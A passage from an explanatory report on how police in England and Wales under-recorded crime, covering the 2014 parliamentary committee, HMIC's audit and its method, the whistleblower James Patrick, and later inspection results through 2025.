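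The committee criticised the statisticians almost as strongly as the police. It said the Home Office, ONS and the Statistics Authority had all been "far too passive", and that ending the audits had been a mistake. It wanted inspectors to audit crime recording every year, and it wanted the Authority never again to grant the mark without verifying the underlying data. It also wanted the Home Office to accept responsibility for data quality and to tell police and crime commissioners not to base targets on recorded crime. It said police forces should stop judging, paying or promoting officers on the basis of these figures alone.

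### The replies

The Home Office replied in July with *The Government Response to the Thirteenth Report* (2014). It welcomed the report and promised national training and accreditation for crime registrars, but refused to set a minimum rank for them, partly because some were not police officers. It also refused to take responsibility for the data, saying this would mean checking 900,000 crime records individually every quarter. It said chief constables were responsible and commissioners should hold them to account.

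The committee's request could be met by checking a sample of records rather than every one, and the Home Secretary had already commissioned an inspection that used a sample. Baker had told MPs in January that the police, the Home Office, ONS and the Authority shared responsibility for accuracy. This gave some support to Jenkin's complaint that nobody seemed ready to accept that responsibility.

The Home Office said that the Home Secretary had actively discouraged commissioners from setting targets but could not insist that they scrap them, because this would arguably undermine the point of having elected commissioners. The committee had proposed only clear guidance, so the Home Office was again rejecting something stronger than the actual proposal. At the January hearing, Jenkin said 13 commissioners, including London's mayor, were still setting specific targets. Baker accepted that national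 targets might well have distorted behaviour, but said that local ones might or might not. He gave no good reason why an officer would respond differently to a target because a local politician had chosen it.

The Statistics Authority responded on 15 September. According to Jenkin, Dilnot confirmed in the response that the aim was to regain the mark by spring 2015. The Authority had also begun to review the risks in other official figures that public bodies use to monitor targets.

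The Police Foundation's *How should we use police targets?* challenged the committee's view of targets more directly. The think tank argued that a few well-chosen targets could improve performance, for instance by making forces put resources into disrupting organised crime. It preferred targets for results to targets for activity, so a force might aim to find weapons rather than carry out a set number of searches. But it agreed with the MPs that targets for cutting recorded crime could lead police to misclassify offences, and suggested more emphasis on public confidence and victim satisfaction.

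The disagreement is therefore narrower than it seems. Police do not control the answers to a survey of victims, but they do record the number of weapons found, so that figure would still need checking. Dilnot had made a similar point to MPs when he said that meeting a target deserved credit only "if it is independently measured".

### What happened to James Patrick

The Met had started disciplinary proceedings against James Patrick before he testified. The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Shooting the messenger*, written the week after the hearing, reported that he faced gross misconduct charges for undermining public confidence in the police with *The Rest is Silence*, a book based on his blog. Jenkin told MPs that the Met also alleged a conflict of interest, although the book's proceeds went to a police charity.

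The whistleblower resigned before the committee published its report. The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Police crime statistics whistleblower resigns* quotes a statement in which he said the decision arose directly from his treatment after making disclosures in good faith. The committee had "grave doubts" that the Met had treated him fairly. It asked the inspectorate to investigate, and recommended that, while an investigation is pending, police whistleblowers have immunity from disciplinary proceedings over raising concerns.

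The Home Office replied that the inspectorate had no power to investigate individual cases but would consider whistleblowing in a wider review of police integrity. It also promised stronger protection for whistleblowers, but this would come too late to help him. Police officers could not claim the interim pay available to other workers in such cases, so his income was due to stop in June, at least two months before his employment tribunal. By October he had withdrawn from the tribunal because, Jenkin told MPs, it had taken too heavy a toll on him and his family, so no tribunal ruled on whether the Met had forced him out.

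## What inspectors found, and what has changed since

On 18 November 2014 the police inspectorate, then called HMIC, published its audit of all 43 territorial forces. *Crime-recording* (2014) estimated that police had recorded 81% of the crimes reported to them, plus or minus two percentage points. The unrecorded 19% came to more than 800,000 crimes a year.

### How the audit worked

HMIC asked each force for its incident logs for the year to October 2013 and any crimes that staff had entered directly in the crime system. Auditors drew a sample, listened to the original calls, decided whether the rules required a crime record and checked whether the force had made one. They discussed the results with each force's crime registrar, and the national registrar rechecked some of the auditors' work.

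HMIC based its national estimate on about 8,000 reports, which contained 6,880 crimes that police should have recorded. Police had recorded 5,705 of them, or 83%. HMIC then weighted the results for the size of each force, the mix of crimes and the way reports came in, which lowered the figure to 81%. The samples from individual forces were too small to rank them reliably. Durham's, for example, contained only 104 crimes that police should have recorded.

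Police had recorded 89% of burglaries and 86% of criminal damage, but only 74% of sexual offences and 67% of violent crimes. Out of 316 reports of rape, auditors found 37 that police had not recorded as crimes.

The true national rate was probably a little below 81%, because auditors could check only reports that had left a trace. One inspector was at a police station counter when a woman reported that someone had stolen her handbag, her phone and £40. The clerk told her there would be no crime record unless she could give the phone's serial number, which the rules do not require, and ignored the bag and the money. HMIC would never have known about the report if the inspector had not been there. Auditors also found about 900 crimes in separate computer systems, many of them used by specialist units such as public protection. Police had recorded only 55% of these crimes, and the national estimate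 did not include them.

HMIC pointed out that the comparison with the Crime Survey also gave 81% for 2013/14. The match is slightly weaker than it looks, because five of the twelve months that HMIC audited fell in the previous year, when the survey comparison gave only about 70%. But two very different methods had both found a large shortfall.

Auditors agreed with the offence police had chosen in 96% of the crime records they checked. This makes it unlikely that police everywhere were downgrading robberies to thefts, though particular forces could still have done so. Most of the missing crimes had never been recorded as crimes.

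### Crimes that police cancelled

In a separate check, auditors reviewed 3,246 no-crime decisions on rape, robbery and violence and judged 664 (20%) to be wrong. The error rate was similar for all three offences. In one case, a 13-year-old had reported that an 18-year-old raped her. Officers investigated properly but found no witnesses or proof. They then cancelled the record, apparently because they did not believe her, although the rules did not allow them to cancel it on doubt alone.

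Auditors found no mistakes among 88 decisions in Staffordshire, but 49 of 88 were wrong in Hampshire. At the Met, 21 of 90 (23%) were wrong, far below James Patrick's figure of 80%, though his covered only sexual offences. HMIC did not weight any of these results and regarded them as indicative only.

Wrongful no-crimes reduced the national total much less than failures to record. Police cancelled 3.1% of the crimes they recorded. If a fifth of all those decisions were wrong, they removed about 0.6% of recorded crime, or some 20,000 crimes a year, compared with more than 800,000 that police never recorded. Hogan-Howe seems to have been right that no-crimes could not explain the fall in crime. In over 800 of the no-crime cases, auditors found no evidence that police had told the victim about the decision.

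### How far targets were to blame

HMIC blamed the failures mainly on poor leadership, poor supervision and ignorance of the rules. Its analysts reviewed the 1,159 crimes that police had logged as incidents but failed to record. They attributed about half to inadequate supervision, 21% to ignorance of particular rules, and over a quarter to victims or police losing contact or to police disbelieving the victim. No reason was recorded in 19% of cases.

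These categories describe how crimes were left out of the figures but reveal little about motive. For example, a sergeant who lets an officer close a burglary report without explanation has supervised badly, whether out of carelessness or to keep the burglary figures down. HMIC accepted that it could not establish motives in every case. In its interim report, it had found it "difficult to conclude that none of these failures" came from unethical behaviour.

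HMIC looked for proof of manipulation and found relatively little. It wrote to 20 people who had given evidence to MPs. Two replied, and neither supplied anything HMIC considered substantive. But witnesses who had left the police were unlikely to have kept the crime files, and what happened to James Patrick may have deterred serving officers from coming forward.

The inspection found some direct evidence of pressure to keep crime figures low. One force had a target for reducing crimes such as burglary and robbery. Its assistant chief constable emailed all staff to complain that the numbers were too high, and told them to investigate reports before recording them. In another force, middle managers competed with each other over crime figures, and officers felt pressure to stay within their targets.

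More than 17,000 officers and staff also answered an online survey by HMIC. According to HMIC's press release, *Victims let down by poor crime-recording*, 39% of the 8,600 who made recording decisions reported that performance and other pressures were distorting those decisions. About a fifth said that in the previous six months they had felt pressure not to record a crime. The 39% is weak evidence of how common the problem was, because people chose whether to take part and four large forces supplied the most answers. It also includes pressures other than targets. Respondents most often mentioned pressure from supervisors and senior managers, followed by workload.

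In NPCC's *Police will work to ensure that the reporting and recording of crime* (2014), a statement on behalf of police chiefs, Jeff Farrar gave a longer list of causes: workload, target culture, poor understanding of the rules, weak supervision and officers using their judgement in victims' interests. He had given the Public Administration Committee an example of the last, in which a parent catches an 11-year-old stealing from a purse and wants a police officer to give the child a talking-to. The rules require a crime record, which the parent may not want. Farrar admitted that such cases were marginal, and they cannot explain why police failed to record a third of violent crimes.

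Professor Mike Hough told the same hearing that numerical targets had markedly affected recording. He suspected that deliberate malpractice accounted for a minority of misrecording. He dated the decline to 2007 and 2008, when the external audits stopped, two official reviews concluded that the police had too much red tape, and the government thinned out its performance indicators. He thought officers had taken these changes as a sign that recording mattered less than before.

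Targets alone don't explain this timing well. Recording was at its best just after 2002, when ministers had gained new powers to set targets but auditors were also visiting every force. It got worse as ministers relaxed and then abolished national targets, though many local ones survived. The pattern by offence doesn't fit very well either, since targets often covered burglary, yet police recorded it better than violence or sexual offences. Burglary victims often need a crime number for their insurance, which makes them harder to ignore. The most likely explanation is that targets gave some officers a reason to leave crimes out, while ignorance of the rules and the end of the audits made it easy for many more crimes to go unrecorded.

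### The repair

HMIC made 13 recommendations, including national training, accreditation for crime registrars and an end to letting forces take up to 72 hours to record a crime. The inspectorate now reports that all 13 are in place.

In the 2015 review of police targets, Curtis concluded that abolishing targets was not enough, because habits and meetings built around numbers could recreate the same pressure. Some of the pressure came from the Home Secretary's speeches about cutting crime, which officers took as a demand for lower figures within the year. Forces also complained that inspectors' comparisons could make them look worse when their recording improved. One sergeant described a target that instead encouraged officers to record assaults as more serious. It rewarded detections of assaults with injury, so after solving an assault without injury, officers would ask the victim whether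 their skin had reddened at any time so that they could reclassify it.

Kent removed all its numerical targets after its own scandal, and by 2015 its audits put recording accuracy at 96%. It had also improved training and supervision, so it is impossible to say how much removing the targets contributed.

Humpherson, the head of regulation at the Statistics Authority, restored National Statistics status to the police homicide figures in *Assessment of Statistics on Crime in England and Wales* (2016). These figures come from a separate Home Office database, for which forces send a detailed return on every killing, and ONS had published evidence of how officials check it. The rest of police recorded crime would remain without the status until ONS could give users similar assurance.

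Inspectors meanwhile went back to the forces. Between 2016 and 2020 they used samples large enough to give a reliable estimate for each one, and graded six forces inadequate. HMICFRS's *How effectively do the police record crime?*, published in August 2025, gives the national recording rates from each round:

| Inspections | All crime | Violent crime | Sexual offences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 80.5% | 66.9% | 74.2% |
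| 2016–20 | 89.7% | 86.8% | 93.6% |
| 2021–22 | 92.9% | 90.0% | 96.2% |
| 2023–25 | 94.8% | 93.6% | 95.9% |

In the audits of 2021 to 2025, the share of crimes recorded still varied between forces, from 86.4% to 98.1%. Forces also continued to miss crimes in incidents they had closed as antisocial behaviour aimed at a particular person, recording only 51.9% of those that inspectors found. Half of the unrecorded crimes in these incidents were harassment.

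HMICFRS estimates that police still fail to record about 285,000 crimes a year. Police recorded 5,309,536 crimes in the year to March 2025, but inspectors think 2.3% of these, about 122,000, should not have been recorded. That leaves about 5,187,000 genuine records. If these are 94.8% of the crimes police should have recorded, the full number is about 5,472,000 (5,187,000 divided by 0.948), which is about 285,000 more.

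The two kinds of error partly cancel out, so the total is only about 3% too low. But an unnecessary record of one person's scratched car does not help a victim whose assault was not recorded.

### Why recorded crime went up

An increase in the recording rate from 80.5% to 94.8% would have raised recorded crime by about 18% (94.8 ÷ 80.5 ≈ 1.18) if the amount of crime and victims' willingness to report it had stayed the same.

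The actual increase was much larger. HMIC's estimate of 800,000 missing crimes implies that police were recording about 3.5 million a year in 2014, so the recorded total had grown by about half by 2025. Better recording explains perhaps a third of that growth. More victims coming forward, changes to the rules and real increases in some crimes could all have contributed to the rest.

In 2013 statisticians worried because recorded crime was falling faster than the Crime Survey's estimate. Since then recorded crime has risen, while the survey's estimate of long-established crimes, such as theft and violence, has fallen. The Office for Statistics Regulation found in May 2024 that the reasons for the latest divergence were still unclear, and asked ONS to investigate. In its February 2025 action plan, ONS said it had examined possible explanations with the Home Office and the inspectorate, and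 would update users every year on how far the two sources can be compared. Better recording must be part of the explanation, but it cannot keep pushing the counts apart for much longer, because even perfect recording would now add only about 5% to recorded crime.

Changes to the Counting Rules can raise or lower the figures even when nobody behaves differently. From 2017, police had to record two crimes when a victim reported harassment, stalking or controlling behaviour together with another offence by the same person. In May 2023 the Home Office reversed this, so police now generally record only the more serious crime, usually the harassment or stalking.

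Suppose 100 people each report that a former partner has stalked them and broken a window. Under the 2017 rule, these reports counted as 200 crimes. A force that recorded both crimes for half of the victims and one for the rest would have recorded 150, a recording rate of 75%. Under the 2023 rule, the same reports count as 100 crimes, so a force that records one for each victim has a recording rate of 100%. Recorded crime has fallen by a third and the recording rate has risen, although the police are no more diligent than before.

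For this reason HMICFRS warns against comparing its latest rates directly with earlier ones, but it says most of the improvement is real. The table supports this, because the rate had already reached 92.9% before the change.

The new rule was also meant to focus officers on the pattern of abuse, but so far it has not worked well. Inspectors checked 301 cases in 16 forces where police should have recorded the harassment, stalking or controlling behaviour as the main crime. In just over half, police had recorded the other offence instead.

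### Recording just in case

Several people, including some in police forces and the inspectorate, HMICFRS, told the Office for Statistics Regulation that pressure from inspections had led some forces to take the attitude "better record a crime in case HMICFRS fails us". Some registrars had also become reluctant to cancel recorded crimes, so the count included records that should have been removed.

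Forces have an incentive to record too many crimes, because a force that recorded every call as a crime, even calls about accidents or lost property, would have a recording rate of 100%.

HMICFRS found 379 unnecessary records among 16,257 crimes, giving its estimate of 2.3%. Some forces had none, while the rate in others reached 5%. Over-recording often occurred in forces that were trying hard to improve. Some of it was defensive, but some officers misunderstood the rules, made duplicate records or treated accidental damage as criminal damage. Inspectors found little evidence of over-recording in 2014, so it has probably grown, but it is still less than half the size of the remaining under-recording.

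### Still without the mark

The Office for Statistics Regulation's 2024 review was a first step towards restoring police recorded crime's National Statistics status. After speaking to nine forces, the inspectorate and the statisticians, the regulator was more confident in the data. The nine forces credited inspections with much of the improvement. But the regulator made ten recommendations that it wanted the responsible bodies to address before it would reassess the figures.

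The regulator's main concern had shifted from the police to the Home Office, which expected forces to check their own data but did not monitor those checks. Forces were using seven different computer systems to record crime, and the regulator doubted that the Home Office understood how these affected the figures. Only the inspectorate audits forces' recording independently, so nobody knows how accurate most forces' records are between inspections.

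In its action plan, ONS promised a study of the computer systems, a revised manual for checking crime records and fuller information for users, all by summer 2025. It set no firm date for the most demanding work, in which the Home Office would collect details of every force's checks each year and then plan how to make them more consistent. This may help to explain why accreditation is taking so long to return. In ONS's *Crime in England and Wales* (2026), published on 23 July, the Crime Survey figures were accredited but police recorded crime was not.

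The audits are becoming less regular. For 2025 to 2027, HMICFRS has folded crime recording into its wider inspections of how forces investigate crime and protect people, and will consider a full audit of a force if it has concerns. This is a reasonable way to save effort, but it carries some risk, because recording deteriorated after officials last decided it was good enough to stop checking every year.

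Ministers also have a numerical goal for crime again, after Labour won the 2024 general election with a promise to halve knife crime within a decade. Police records are the obvious way to measure progress, since ONS prefers them to the survey for offences involving weapons. Forces used to rely on officers to mark crimes that involved a knife, but now use software that searches crime records for mentions of one. An officer can no longer lower the figure just by leaving the marker off, but the count still misses any knife crime that police don't record.
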